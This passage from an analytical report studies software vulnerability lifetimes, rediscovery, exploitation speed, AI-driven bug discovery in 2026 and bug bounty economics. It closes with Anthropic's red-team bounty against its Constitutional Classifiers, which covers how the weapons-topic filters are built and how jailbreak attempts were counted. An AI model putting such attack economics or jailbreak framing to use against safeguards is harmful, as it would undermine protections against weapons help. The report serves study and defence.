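The lifetimes that Alexopoulos and colleagues measured closely follow an exponential distribution, at least up to about 5,000 days. This means that, of the flaws someone eventually fixes, about 22% of those still present disappear each year, whether they are one year old or ten. If some flaws had been much harder to find than others, the survivors would have become steadily harder to find and the yearly share would have dropped. In this respect the data look more like Anderson's equal bugs than like the IBM pattern. But the study could include only flaws that somebody had found, so the hardest ones are missing.

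The average age of vulnerabilities when programmers fix them is rising by about 43 days per year across the whole collection. Of the 11 projects, Chromium, Linux and Apache's web server showed a clear increase, and Firefox was among four with no particular trend. Alexopoulos and colleagues thought it more likely that programmers were introducing flaws about as fast as they fixed them, or faster, than that they were introducing fewer. If programmers were introducing fewer, mostly old flaws would remain, which would raise the average age but also change the shape of the distribution, because young flaws would become scarce. Alexopoulos and colleagues found that the shape stayed exponential while the average grew.

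More encouragingly, they also found that vulnerable code was younger on average than the code around it, and that in Chromium the gap was widening. Some old parts of the program seem to have matured to the point where people rarely find vulnerabilities in them. The supply of vulnerabilities does run down in code that stays the same, while new code adds more elsewhere.

### Secret exploits and rediscovery

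Public records show when defenders learned of a flaw, but an attacker may have known about it for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), published by the RAND Corporation, a US research organization, uses rare data from the attacker's side. A private group gave RAND data on 207 exploits that it had developed or bought between 2002 and 2016. Some of the group's members had worked for governments, and governments used many of its products. The group stayed anonymous and withheld about 20 to 30 exploits that were too sensitive to share.

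More than half of the vulnerabilities were still publicly unknown when the study ended in March 2016. Leaving them out would have made lifetimes look too short, so Ablon and Bogart used the methods medical researchers use for patients still alive at the end of a trial. They estimated that a vulnerability stays secret for 6.9 years on average after the private group finds it, with a likely range of 5.4 to 8.8 years. A quarter become public within a year and a half, and another quarter stay secret for more than nine and a half years. The type of flaw and type of software made no detectable difference, but the sample was too small to rule out an effect.

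Once the group had a suitable vulnerability, its developers took a median of 22 days to build a working exploit. They finished 71% of exploits within a month, while 10% took more than 90 days. These figures exclude the time spent finding the vulnerability, so they cover only part of the attacker's effort. Still, about three weeks of development gave the group access that lasted for years on average, provided the target kept running the vulnerable software. Exploits that the group bought from outsiders lasted only 1.4 years on average.

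The study also measured rediscovery. In the median year, outsiders found and disclosed 5.76% of the group's stock. They found 0.87% in a typical 90-day period and 40% over the full 14 years. The yearly figure is better read as a rough indication than as a constant, because the years varied widely and a steady loss that produced the average life of 6.9 years would remove about 13% of the stock a year.

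The same year, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) reported higher numbers in *Taking Stock*. They examined vulnerability records from four widely used products and counted the flaws that more than one party had discovered.

| Vulnerabilities examined | Period | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|---|
| Private group's stock (Ablon and Bogart) | 90 days | 0.87% (median) |
| Private group's stock | 365 days | 5.76% (median) |
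| Private group's stock | 14 years | 40% |
| 1,739 in Chrome (Herr and colleagues) | 2009–2016 | 6.2% |
| 473 in Firefox | 2012–2016 | 17.1% |
| 352 in Android | 2015–2016 | 21.9% |
| 85 in OpenSSL, an encryption library | 2014–2016 | 2.4% |
| All four products | 2009–2016 | 10.1% |

The choice of data explains much of the difference. Herr and colleagues studied flaws that people had already reported to well-known projects, so public researchers could find every flaw in their sample. Ablon and Bogart started with flaws that a skilled group had kept secret and asked how many the public later found. They suggest that private groups look for different vulnerabilities and use different methods. Automated testing, for example, often finds different flaws than reading code does.

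The figures also cover different lengths of time. The 10.1% is a share of the whole sample, not a yearly rate. Nobody can independently discover a flaw after the software's maker has announced it, so most of these duplicates must have arrived before the announcement. The share also depends on the mix of products, and rises to 17.6% without Chrome, which supplies two-thirds of the sample.

The RAND figure is probably the better guide for a government or criminal group with a stock of carefully chosen exploits, and the higher figures for an ordinary flaw in a popular product. Neither study measured how often two attackers hold the same vulnerability. Ablon and Bogart wanted to, but they couldn't obtain a second private collection. They used public discoveries instead, which they call a weak assumption.

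A low rediscovery rate has two possible causes. Vulnerabilities may be so plentiful that two searchers rarely find the same one, as in Anderson's example. Fixing one then gives little protection, because the attacker can soon find another. Or vulnerabilities may be rare and hard to find, so that an attacker who loses one to a fix will struggle to replace it. The rediscovery rate alone isn't enough to determine which explanation is right. In either case, a defender who finds and repairs one flaw at a time will only occasionally remove one that a particular attacker already has.

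### Why new software gets a honeymoon

*Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) examined 700 releases of 38 popular software packages. In 62% of releases, the time from release to the first publicly reported vulnerability was longer than the time from the first to the second, which the paper calls the honeymoon effect. We would expect the reverse if the easiest flaws were found first, because a program would then be in most danger just after its release. The median release went 110 days before its first reported vulnerability.

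If vulnerabilities were found at random and at a steady rate, the first interval would be longer than the second in half of the releases. The excess over 50% is therefore moderate, and the 700 releases are not independent, because successive versions of a program share code. But an early rush to find easy flaws should have pushed the figure below 50%, and there is no sign of that.

In 77% of cases, the first vulnerability found in a release also affected earlier versions, where it had gone unnoticed. When the first vulnerability was new to the release, the honeymoon was almost twice as long relative to the interval between the first and second vulnerabilities. Clark and colleagues concluded that attackers' familiarity with the code matters more at this stage than the code's quality. People looking for flaws have to learn how a program works before they can find them, so old code carried over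 into a new version gives them a head start.

They offer three explanations for why the second flaw is found faster than the first. It may resemble the first, the tools built to find the first may also work on it, or news of the first may attract more searchers. They didn't test which was responsible. Under all three, the first months after release are a poor guide to a product's later security, because few reports may only mean that few people have learned the system.

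Clark and colleagues found that about a fifth of releases had no honeymoon, because they contained an already public vulnerability on the day they came out. Including these releases lowered the median time to the first exploitable vulnerability from 110 days to 83.

### Removing a whole class of flaw

Memory errors, which include Anderson's stack overflows, are the best-known flaws that a single change can prevent in large numbers. They occur when a program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for it, or uses memory it has already released. OpenBSD and Firefox are written largely in C and C++, which permit such errors. Of the 1,259 Firefox vulnerabilities whose type Shi and colleagues could determine, 294 were buffer overflows or uses of released memory, and other categories contained additional memory errors.

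A memory-safe language such as Rust prevents most of these errors, either when the code compiles or when it runs. Google adopted such languages for much of the new code in Android and left most of the old code in place. In November 2025, it reported that memory errors made up less than 20% of Android's vulnerabilities, down from 76% in 2019. The yearly number of memory errors also fell, from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022, so their share did not shrink only because other flaws became more common.

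The lifetimes measured by Alexopoulos and colleagues help explain how writing new code in memory-safe languages can reduce memory errors without rewriting the old code. Suppose programmers stop adding memory errors and the existing ones disappear at the average rate in that study. About 30% of the flaws that people would eventually have found would remain after five years, and about 9% after ten. Memory-safe languages don't prevent other kinds of mistake, such as a missing check on who may read a file.

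Formal verification can go further. A programmer states a property that the code must have and proves that it holds for every input the statement covers, and a computer checks each step of the proof. This used to take far too much work for most software. The proof for seL4, the core of a small operating system, took 20 person-years. In October 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, announced with its partner Theorem that Claude had written machine-checked proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. In some cases, Claude first had to fix bugs that made the property false.

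No observation can show that a system is secure, as Herley pointed out, but a proof can show that it has a specific property that somebody wrote down. One of the 123 results shows that single-threaded test programs built from a certain library can't crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. It doesn't cover larger inputs, programs that run several tasks at once, or mistakes unrelated to memory. Within those limits, an attacker gains nothing by searching further. The defender has to repeat the proof when the code changes, so how much software can be protected this way will depend on how much work that takes.

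### What AI has changed in 2026

Earlier automation shows why a burst of discoveries is hard to interpret. Around 2016, open-source projects widely adopted modern fuzzers, tools that feed a program many altered inputs and watch for crashes. Alexopoulos and colleagues expected these tools to uncover many old memory errors at first, which would raise the average age of the flaws programmers fixed. They then expected the average age to fall as the tools caught new errors soon after programmers made them.

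Neither change was visible in Linux, where the lifetimes of memory errors followed the same trend as those of other flaws through 2020. One reason may be that many errors found by fuzzers never receive an official vulnerability number and so don't enter the data. Most of the more than 3,000 Linux bugs that the fuzzer syzkaller had found and programmers had fixed had no such number. Another reason is that each new technique exposed flaws in code that people thought they had already checked. Researchers reported a batch of flaws in the Linux code for USB devices in 2017 and another in 2019, and a new method then found more.

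Early in 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in Firefox in two weeks, and Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity. In April, Mozilla said that Firefox 150 fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview. Shi and colleagues collected 1,630 vulnerabilities over nine years, or about 180 a year, so this single release fixed roughly eighteen months' worth at the old rate. The comparison is approximate because one official vulnerability number can cover several bugs.

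These numbers are good evidence that AI has raised the rate of discovery, at least for a project that works closely with a developer of leading models. They don't yet show that the supply of flaws is running out. Mozilla argued that defects are finite and that defenders can now hope to find them all. But the 271 new discoveries also show how many flaws earlier methods had missed in a browser that experts had searched for years. If Mozilla is right, repeated searches of unchanged code should find fewer flaws, even with a stronger model, and most of the flaws Mozilla still finds in Firefox should be recent. If each new model instead uncovers another large batch of old flaws, Firefox will look more like the USB code in Linux.

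The effect on rediscovery is less certain. The data behind both the RAND estimate and that of Herr and colleagues end in 2016, before anyone could search code with a capable language model. If attackers and defenders now run similar models on the same code, they should find the same flaws more often, as Garfinkel and Dafoe suggested for automated tools in general. A secret vulnerability would then lose its value faster. At a rediscovery rate of 5.76% a year, a vulnerability has an even chance of staying secret for almost 12 years, compared with one year at a rate of 50%.

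Mozilla's totals aren't enough to tell whether this is happening, because they don't include how many of the 271 vulnerabilities an attacker already held. Software projects could learn more by repeating Herr and colleagues' count and recording which reporters used AI. If duplicates rose only among AI users, that would suggest that the models search in the same places. More matches between AI users' reports and exploits caught in real attacks would be stronger evidence that defenders are using up attackers' supply of vulnerabilities.

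## Which vulnerabilities are exploited and how fast they are fixed

Attackers leave most known vulnerabilities alone. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) cites earlier research in which attacks on web users concentrated on about 100 of the 50,000 vulnerabilities then on record. Most people also ignore much security advice and come to no harm in a typical year. Nearly every computer has at least one flaw, so these findings are hard to reconcile with the argument that one flaw is all an attacker needs.

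### Why most possible attacks don't pay

*Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (Florêncio and Herley, 2011) attributes the gap to the scale at which criminals work. A determined attacker with a single target can look for its weakest point, but a criminal who attacks millions of people has to make a profit on average, and that average depends on the combined effort of everyone under attack. In the paper's example, an attacker who knows the name of a user's dog may occasionally be able to guess a bank password based on it, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

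To use invented numbers, suppose an attacker spends $10 of labor to learn a person's dog's name and try it as their password, and can steal $2,000 if it works. Against one person who uses the dog's name, the attack earns $1,990. Against a million people, it costs $10 million. If 1% of them use their dog's name, the attacker gets into 10,000 accounts. If the banks reverse most of the transfers and the attacker keeps the money from only 500 accounts, the attack brings in $1 million, a net loss of $9 million.

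The attack becomes profitable once the cost per person falls below $1. If an AI agent did the research for 50 cents a person, the attacker would make $500,000, even though the users' passwords would be no weaker. The protection Florêncio and Herley describe therefore lasts only as long as attacks that need individual attention stay expensive.

Herley's later article, *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, considers whether an attacker could do better by choosing targets. In its example, only one person in 2,000 is profitable, and the attacker needs one in 200 to break even. The attacker therefore needs a visible sign that is at least 10 times as common among profitable targets as among everyone else. Suppose a sign appears on a fifth of the profitable targets and 1% of the others. An attacker who tries only people with the sign spends $101,000 on about 10,100 attempts and takes $200,000 from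 100 profitable targets, but misses the other 400.

Such signs are hard to find. Herley compares them with mammograms, which flag about 94% of cancers and 6.5% of healthy patients, a ratio of 14.5. Doctors reached that ratio after decades of work with many confirmed cases, whereas a criminal has to find victims before learning which signs identify them.

An attacker who gets into an account must also find a way to get money out of it. Herley cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners only $2.7 million. This part of the argument is now dated, since the article mentions ransomware only briefly. Ransomware has since become a major criminal business, partly because the victim pays the attacker directly.

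The argument doesn't apply to attackers who want something other than money. A government may pay far more for access to a dissident's phone than any thief could earn from it, and causing damage may be enough for an ideologue. Herley describes an attack on the journalist Mat Honan, in which the attackers spent several hours taking over a Twitter account and wiping several devices. Honan suffered no direct financial loss, and an attacker who needed a profit would probably not have bothered.

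It is also weak for very valuable targets. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, an attacker who puts effort into each target needs the value to be visible and concentrated in a few places. The files that contain a leading AI model probably meet both conditions. Someone who wants one dangerous answer from a chat model also doesn't need attacks to be profitable on average.

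### Attackers reuse old exploits

Allodi and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the choice of exploit. A reliable exploit is expensive to build but costs little to keep using. Its income falls slowly because people are slow to install patches. A second exploit for the same version of a program adds little income, since it mostly reaches machines the first already reaches. A "work-averse" attacker should therefore keep using an old exploit until it is no longer profitable, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and build about one exploit per software version.

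They tested this on records from the security company Symantec, whose products had logged attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. The data date from July 2013 and include 1,573 distinct signatures, the patterns by which Symantec recognizes an attack. The "two million attack signatures" in the paper's title are observations of pairs of attacks on similar machines.

The second attack in a pair usually targeted the same vulnerability as the first. A new vulnerability became the more likely target only when the two attacks were about 800 days apart. At 1,000 days, attackers still used the same exploit in about 20% of cases.

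The one clear exception was Internet Explorer 7, where attackers used two different flaws in the same version. The published exploit for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the exploit for the other, so the second took almost no work to build. In the model, an attacker whose costs fall to zero can use every flaw available. If AI greatly lowers the cost of writing exploits, attackers could use multiple flaws in the same version of a program more often.

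The evidence for work aversion is only suggestive. The statistical model explains about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked, and Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of skilled exploit writers could produce the same pattern. Symantec's products recognize attacks by known signatures, so they may miss a new exploit for some time, which would make attackers look slower than they are. The model is meant for mass attackers, not for groups that pick a few valuable targets and build tools for them.

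If the finding is right, the number of flaws left in a product matters less to mass attackers than Anderson's example of a million bugs suggests. They need only one exploit that keeps working, and how long it works depends on how quickly people install the patch.

### The race between repair and exploitation

The best data on that question come from Kenna Security, which helps organizations track their vulnerabilities, and the Cyentia Institute, a research firm that analyzed Kenna's records. Cyentia's *Prioritization to Prediction, Vol. 6* (2020) found evidence that, by mid-2020, attackers had exploited 473 of the more than 18,000 vulnerabilities published in 2019. It plots two curves for those 473, one for repair and one for attack.

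| | Repair | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|
| What the curve shows | Share of affected machines that organizations have fixed | Share of the organizations that ever detect an attack that have done so by then |
| Reaches 50% | About 1 month after the patch | About 2.5 months |
| Reaches 80% | About 5 months | About 6 months |

Defenders reach the 50% and 80% marks first, but attackers led for about 9 of the 15 months studied. The Cyentia Institute's *Who Has the Advantage*, a commentary on the same data, helps explain why. The 15 months begin three months before the patch, when some attackers are already at work and almost nobody can repair anything. Attackers stay ahead until about a week after the patch. Defenders then lead for about six months, during which both curves pass the two marks. After that, repair slows because the remaining machines are hard to find or fix, and attackers take the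 lead again.

The attackers' second lead is less alarming than it sounds. The attack curve always ends at 100% because it shows attacks as a share of their eventual peak, while the repair curve can level off at 85% or 90%. The peak is also usually low. Only 6% of the 473 vulnerabilities were ever detected by more than one organization in 100, so "half the peak" often means fewer than one in 200.

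A larger follow-up, the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction Volume 7*, covered two years and found defenders ahead the whole time. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the follow-up started the clock when the vulnerability was published, not when the patch appeared. A longer study also includes later attacks, which raises the peak and so lowers the share of it that attackers have reached by any given month. Which side is ahead depends heavily on such choices, so the half-way times are probably more useful.

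When someone published exploit code before the patch existed, attacks in the first study came 47 days earlier on average and attackers led for 12 of the 15 months. In the follow-up, attacks on such flaws came 98 days earlier, and organizations repaired them slightly more slowly. The follow-up also found that exploited flaws with public exploit code drew nearly 15 times as much attack activity as those without. Some of that difference may arise because people write exploit code for flaws that attackers would have targeted anyway.

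Results also vary widely by vendor, which the averages don't show. Organizations fixed half of their vulnerabilities in Google and Microsoft products in about 22 days, but took about 900 days for Linux and SAP business software. Defenders led in all 24 months for Google and Microsoft, but in only three for Siemens, which makes industrial equipment, and WordPress, which runs websites.

Repair speed varied much more between products than attack speed did, so who led depended mostly on how quickly defenders made repairs. The Cyentia Institute credits Google and Microsoft's results partly to frequent automatic updates. A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can update it for every user at once, once it has a fix. Kenna's customers pay for help with patching, so other organizations may well be slower.

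### More flaws, and faster attacks

All of these data predate the surge in vulnerabilities found by AI. Public records give each vulnerability a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. By November 13, 2026, the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVEs for the year, according to *100.000 CVEs* (2026) from the German AI news site KIberblick. A slightly different count was 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025.

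Zero Day Clock, a website that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, recorded 57,883 vulnerabilities in the first eight months of 2026. If the counts are comparable, about 40,000 more followed in the next eleven weeks. A VulnCheck researcher attributes most of the year's surge to people using AI to search for vulnerabilities. Zero Day Clock also notes that more organizations are now allowed to assign CVE numbers to vulnerabilities, which has raised the total over the years without making any software less secure.

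VulnCheck reports that attackers exploit about 1.4% of vulnerabilities and that this share has held steady. The total number of vulnerabilities has doubled, so a steady share would mean that the number exploited has also doubled, from about 700 to about 1,400. The share could still rise for the newest vulnerabilities, because attackers have had little time to exploit them. Cyentia's earlier figure of 3.7%, for vulnerabilities published from 2017 to 2020, came from different sensors, so it doesn't show that the share has since fallen.

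The number of flaws is a poor measure of harm. When a researcher uses AI to find a flaw and the maker fixes it before anyone attacks, the count rises even though the danger falls. CVE totals also don't measure how many machines attackers reach or how much victims lose. They do affect defenders indirectly, because someone has to sort through 100,000 reports to find the 1,400 that matter, which may delay important patches.

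So far, attackers have made little visible use of the flaws that AI has found. *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* (Poireault, July 2026) reported a VulnCheck researcher's view that AI was helping people who look for vulnerabilities more than people who exploit them. By November, attackers had exploited 2 of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, according to VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). At the usual exploitation rate of 1.4%, they would have exploited about six. The difference could be due to chance, or to attackers having had little time, since all of these flaws are recent.

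Attackers now move quickly on the flaws they choose to exploit. CrowdSec's *What 500,000 servers saw* (2026) timed the first attacks on 332 exploited vulnerabilities between late 2024 and mid-2026. Attackers attempted to exploit 36% of them within a day of publication, another 27% within a week and another 22% within a month. Pogorelec (2026), in *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure*, reports a similar one-week figure from the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter of 2026.

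These percentages cover only the vulnerabilities that attackers exploit. If 36% of the exploited 1.4% are attacked within a day, that is about one in 200 published vulnerabilities. The figures also somewhat overstate the speed of attacks, because a flaw published in early 2026 and first attacked in 2027 can't yet appear in the data.

Some evidence suggests that vulnerabilities are being exploited sooner after publication. Rapid7's *2026 Global Threat Landscape Report* (2026) measured the time from a vulnerability's publication to its appearance in the US government's catalog of exploited vulnerabilities. Between 2024 and 2025, the median fell from 8.5 days to 5.0 and the mean from 61.0 to 28.5. Part of the drop may come from faster reporting, since the catalog dates each entry by when officials added it. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in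 the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

Attackers were both fast and selective in a November 2026 case involving OpenEMR, a free medical records program that an estimated 100,000 providers use. More than 100 OpenEMR vulnerabilities were made public that month, and VulnCheck set up decoy installations to record attacks. *OpenEMR Electronic Health Record Platform Under Siege* (Baines, 2026) reports that attackers began exploiting five of the new flaws within 24 hours. Over 23 days, the decoys recorded more than 1,000 attacks from 12 internet addresses, but the attackers used only six of the new flaws and two older ones. None of the eight appeared in the US government's catalog, so lists of exploited vulnerabilities can miss real attacks.

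Attackers also still use old exploits. In the first week of September 2026, decoy machines tracked by Zero Day Clock recorded attempts to exploit flaws published in 2017, 2018 and 2019. These attempts can only succeed because some owners still haven't installed patches that are years old.

Repair doesn't seem to be getting faster. *Only 26% of Detected CISA Known Exploited Vulnerabilities Were Fully Remediated* (Sultan, 2026) reports data from the telecommunications company Verizon showing that organizations had completely fixed only about a quarter of the vulnerabilities they had detected from the government's catalog, and that repair times had risen. The Kenna studies counted individual machines, so their figures aren't directly comparable. Still, for ordinary software, the claim that attackers increasingly outpace defenders has real support when measured in time, because the flaws attackers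 choose are exploited sooner while repair is no faster. None of these sources measured whether attacks also became cheaper relative to defense.

### The backlog of AI-found flaws

Somebody has to write a patch before anyone can install it. In April 2026, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gives selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities in critical software. Anthropic also reports flaws to open-source projects itself and keeps a public record of those flaws. On November 2, that record listed 37,966 findings and 217 fixes, which VulnCheck called "a staggering failure".

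A fairer comparison counts fixes against the flaws reported to the projects concerned rather than all 37,966 candidates, because nobody can fix a flaw before hearing about it. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Dashboard Lists 37,966 Vulnerability Candidates, 6,009 Confirmed Valid* (2026) explains that a model produced the candidates. Outside reviewers had examined 6,376 of them and confirmed 6,009. Anthropic's record marked 5,087 as reported, although VulnCheck believes that a bug inflates this number. That makes the fix rate 217 out of 5,087, or about 4%.

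The count of fixes was also out of date. VulnCheck had found 442 CVE numbers credited to Anthropic, about twice the number of recorded fixes. By November 30, confirmed patches had reached 629, or 12% of the reported flaws, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). The count jumped in four weeks after rising by only 15 in the previous eight, which probably reflects better record keeping as well as faster repair. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) points out that the public record also omits flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find in their own products and quietly fix.

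Even on the most favorable reading, more than 4,000 reported flaws had no confirmed patch. Volunteers maintain many open-source projects, and checking even a wrong report takes time. Anthropic now also runs a service that sends AI findings without human review to projects that ask for them. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports from this service. They confirmed six, all of low severity, and had yet to assess nine.

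Unfixed flaws become more dangerous if other people can find them with similar models. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) reports more rediscovery as models improve, but gives no rate. VulnCheck noted that the number of Anthropic's findings marked as duplicates rose from 2 to more than 1,600 between September and November, and suggested that other people are finding the flaws first. The sudden rise could also come from a change in how Anthropic labels its findings, and some of the duplicates may be flaws that its own searches found twice.

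In response, Anthropic will give software makers less time to fix flaws before it publishes them. For flaws it reports from January 2027, it will normally wait 30 days if the severity is high or critical and 45 days otherwise, instead of 90 days for all of them. It will also send a suggested patch where it can, and will negotiate longer deadlines for systems that are hard to update, such as critical infrastructure. By Rescorla's reasoning, more rediscovery strengthens the case for publishing.

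A disclosure deadline may pass before a patch is ready. The Kenna data suggest that attackers gain most when exploit code comes out before a patch. A detailed report can make such code easier to write. A shorter deadline helps if maintainers are slow because nothing has forced them to hurry, but if they are slow because they have more reports than they can read, its main effect will be to make unfixed flaws public.

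## What bug bounty records show, for software and for AI models

In a bug bounty, a software or AI developer publishes a list of targets and rewards, outsiders search for flaws, and the developer's reviewers decide which reports are valid and how much to pay for each. The records therefore show how much the developer paid per flaw, how many people earned a reward and how many valid reports arrived each month.

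Bug bounty records omit flaws that the finder sold, kept for an attack or didn't bother to write up. Most also don't show how many hours people spent searching, because bounty hunters can test a copy of a browser at home and contact the maker only when they find something. Findings per hour would be the best sign of whether flaws are becoming scarce, but that figure is rarely available for ordinary software. Bounties for AI models give a better record of effort because, unless the model is open-weight, every attempted jailbreak has to pass through the developer's servers, where the developer can count the failures.

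### What Chrome and Firefox paid

Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner (2013), in *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs*, compared three years of bounties for Chrome and Firefox. Google paid about $580,000 for 501 flaws in Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Mozilla paid about $570,000 for 190 flaws in Firefox, at a fixed $3,000 each. Google usually paid small amounts but occasionally offered a large prize. Bounty hunters, most of whom earned only one reward, found 28% of the patched flaws listed in Chrome's security advisories in that period and 24% of those in Firefox's.

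Finifter and colleagues concluded that both programs were good value. According to the trade publication SecurityWeek, they estimated that the programs were between two and several hundred times as cost-effective as hiring expert researchers. Their cost figures appear to include only the rewards, not the pay of the staff who read the reports, and that omission matters much more now than it did in 2013.

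For 2024, Google (2025) reported 337 valid security bugs in Chrome and $3.4 million in rewards to 137 people, or about $10,100 per bug. That is almost nine times the earlier price, and general inflation explains only a small part of the increase. The yearly number of bugs also doubled, from about 167, so flaws in Chrome had clearly not run out.

If the average reward rose because flaws had become harder to find, attackers face the same difficulty and the rise is partly good news for defenders. But Google sets its own rewards, and it may have decided to pay more or to ask for more serious flaws. The rise is consistent with all of these explanations.

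A sudden change in rewards is more informative. In July 2024, Google raised the top reward in its main program from $31,337 to $101,010, after about a decade without a substantial increase. Wang, Banchio and colleagues (2025), in *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties*, compared the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. They work at Google and had access to its internal records.

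Valid reports of severe flaws rose 55%, from 9.9 to 15.3 a month, while the average payment per report rose 230%, from about $2,300 to $7,600. Dividing the first percentage by the second gives an elasticity of 0.24. Google's monthly payments for severe flaws rose from about $23,000 to $116,000, so each additional flaw cost about $17,000. That is more than twice the new average payment, because Google also paid the higher rate for flaws that people would have reported anyway.

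Reports of flaws in Google's most sensitive products rose far more when rewards increased. Wang and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 7.2 for them, with a wide range of 2.2 to 32 because there were so few. Reports to Google's programs that kept their old rewards did not change significantly, which makes it more likely that the higher rewards caused the increase.

The higher rewards didn't bring in more newcomers. The additional valuable reports came from veterans who switched to harder targets and from a small group of very productive new hunters. Wang and colleagues suggest that some of these new hunters may have left other companies' programs. If so, those companies may have lost some of the reports that Google gained.

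### More hunters, and less for each of them

Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public programs on HackerOne, a platform that runs bounties for many organizations. They found that a hunter's expected payoff within one program falls quickly. The frequency of a hunter's k-th find is proportional to k<sup>−1.85</sup>, so a tenth find is about 1.4% as common as a first. Total earnings grow with k<sup>1.40</sup>, so a hunter with ten finds has earned about 25 times as much as a hunter with one. Multiplying the two gives an expected payoff proportional to k<sup>−0.45</sup>, which at the tenth find is about 35% of what it was at the first.

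Across all programs together, the expected payoff rises slightly with each find, so it makes sense for hunters to move between programs, and they do. For each new program launched in a given month, an existing program received roughly one fewer report that month.

The maker's returns don't diminish as long as new hunters keep joining. The number of flaws found in a program grew with the number of hunters to the power 1.10, so programs with twice as many hunters had about 2.1 times as many finds. Maillart and colleagues infer that each hunter has a particular mix of skills and has little left to find after applying it, while the next hunter has a different mix. This supports Anderson's assumption that different testers find different bugs, which helps hostile newcomers as well as friendly ones.

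The exponent of 1.10 comes from comparing different programs, not from adding hunters to the same one. A large or carelessly built product contains more flaws and may attract more hunters for that reason, which would produce the same pattern. Maillart and colleagues also had no data on how many hours hunters worked, so a hunter who stopped after three finds may have run out of ideas or noticed a better-paid program.

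Bug discoveries were most frequent just after a program opened, and their rate then declined in proportion to t<sup>−0.4</sup>, where t is the time since launch. The rate in week 10 was therefore about 40% of the rate in week 1. Using later data, Walshe and Simpson's *An Empirical Study of Bug Bounty Programs* followed six programs on HackerOne and found a roughly constant rate after the initial surge. The two results are closer than they appear, because a t<sup>−0.4</sup> decline lowers the rate by only 24% as a program goes from one year old to two.

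An average program in Walshe and Simpson's data cost about $84,000 a year and brought in 156 valid reports, including about 13 critical ones. A steady supply of reports at that price could mean that flaws are plentiful, or that the owners kept adding new code. Walshe and Simpson also found almost no relationship between a program's average reward and its number of reports. Wang and colleagues' result is better evidence of how rewards affect reporting because they followed the same program through a change in its rewards.

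### When a report costs almost nothing to write

The effort of finding and describing a flaw used to discourage bad reports. A language model can now write a plausible report in seconds, but a reviewer may need hours to confirm that the flaw doesn't exist. Suppose, for illustration, that one report in 100 is valid and earns a $500 bounty. Submitting reports is then profitable if each costs less than $5 to produce. If a reviewer costs $100 an hour and spends an hour on each report, the product's maker pays $10,000 for review per valid report, in addition to the bounty.

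The open-source project curl ended its bounty in January 2026 because of such reports. According to the Linux news site LWN, its lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, first asked people to declare whether they had used AI. This worked for three or four reports before people stopped admitting it. He then tried bans, which people could evade by opening a new account, and public shaming, which helped a little. In a notice quoted in TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project said the bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems. But Stenberg also knew of more than a hundred good AI-assisted reports that had led to corrections, according to *curl Removes Bug Bounties*.

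Larger organizations changed their terms too. The Internet Bug Bounty temporarily stopped taking reports, according to ThaiCERT's *Google Revamps Bug Bounty Strategy, Raises Android Rewards to $1.5 Million* (2026). In July, GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). In October, Google stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty because invalid AI-written submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. Google had already warned in March about reports of nonexistent bugs (Keverenge, 2026, *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports*).

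Google paid 747 people $17.1 million for reporting flaws in 2025, up from $11.8 million to 660 people in 2024, according to heise online's *Google*. ThaiCERT reports that Google expects to pay even more in 2026 and wants bug hunters to concentrate on complex flaws that AI still has trouble finding. The new top reward of $1.5 million for Android is part of that plan.

For ordinary software, the number of reports has become a poor measure of how many flaws people are finding. The changes also have a drawback for security. A program that admits only hunters with a good record will read fewer worthless reports, but it will also shut out newcomers, who accounted for much of a bounty's value in Maillart and colleagues' data.

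### Constitutional Classifiers: the first two tests

The most detailed bounty record for an AI safeguard comes from Anthropic, for its Constitutional Classifiers. These filters check conversations for help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic first writes a list of permitted and forbidden topics, which it calls a constitution. A language model uses the list to write many examples of harmless and harmful conversations, and Anthropic trains the filters on them. In the original design, one filter checks the user's input and another checks the answer as the model produces it, so the second can stop an answer partway through.

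For *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Participants had to get answers to ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a report. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high as a typical answer from a model without safeguards, and a universal jailbreak had to meet that standard on all ten questions. Sharma and colleagues estimate the total effort at 4,720 hours, with a likely range of 3,242 to 7,417, so they describe it as "over 3,000 hours."

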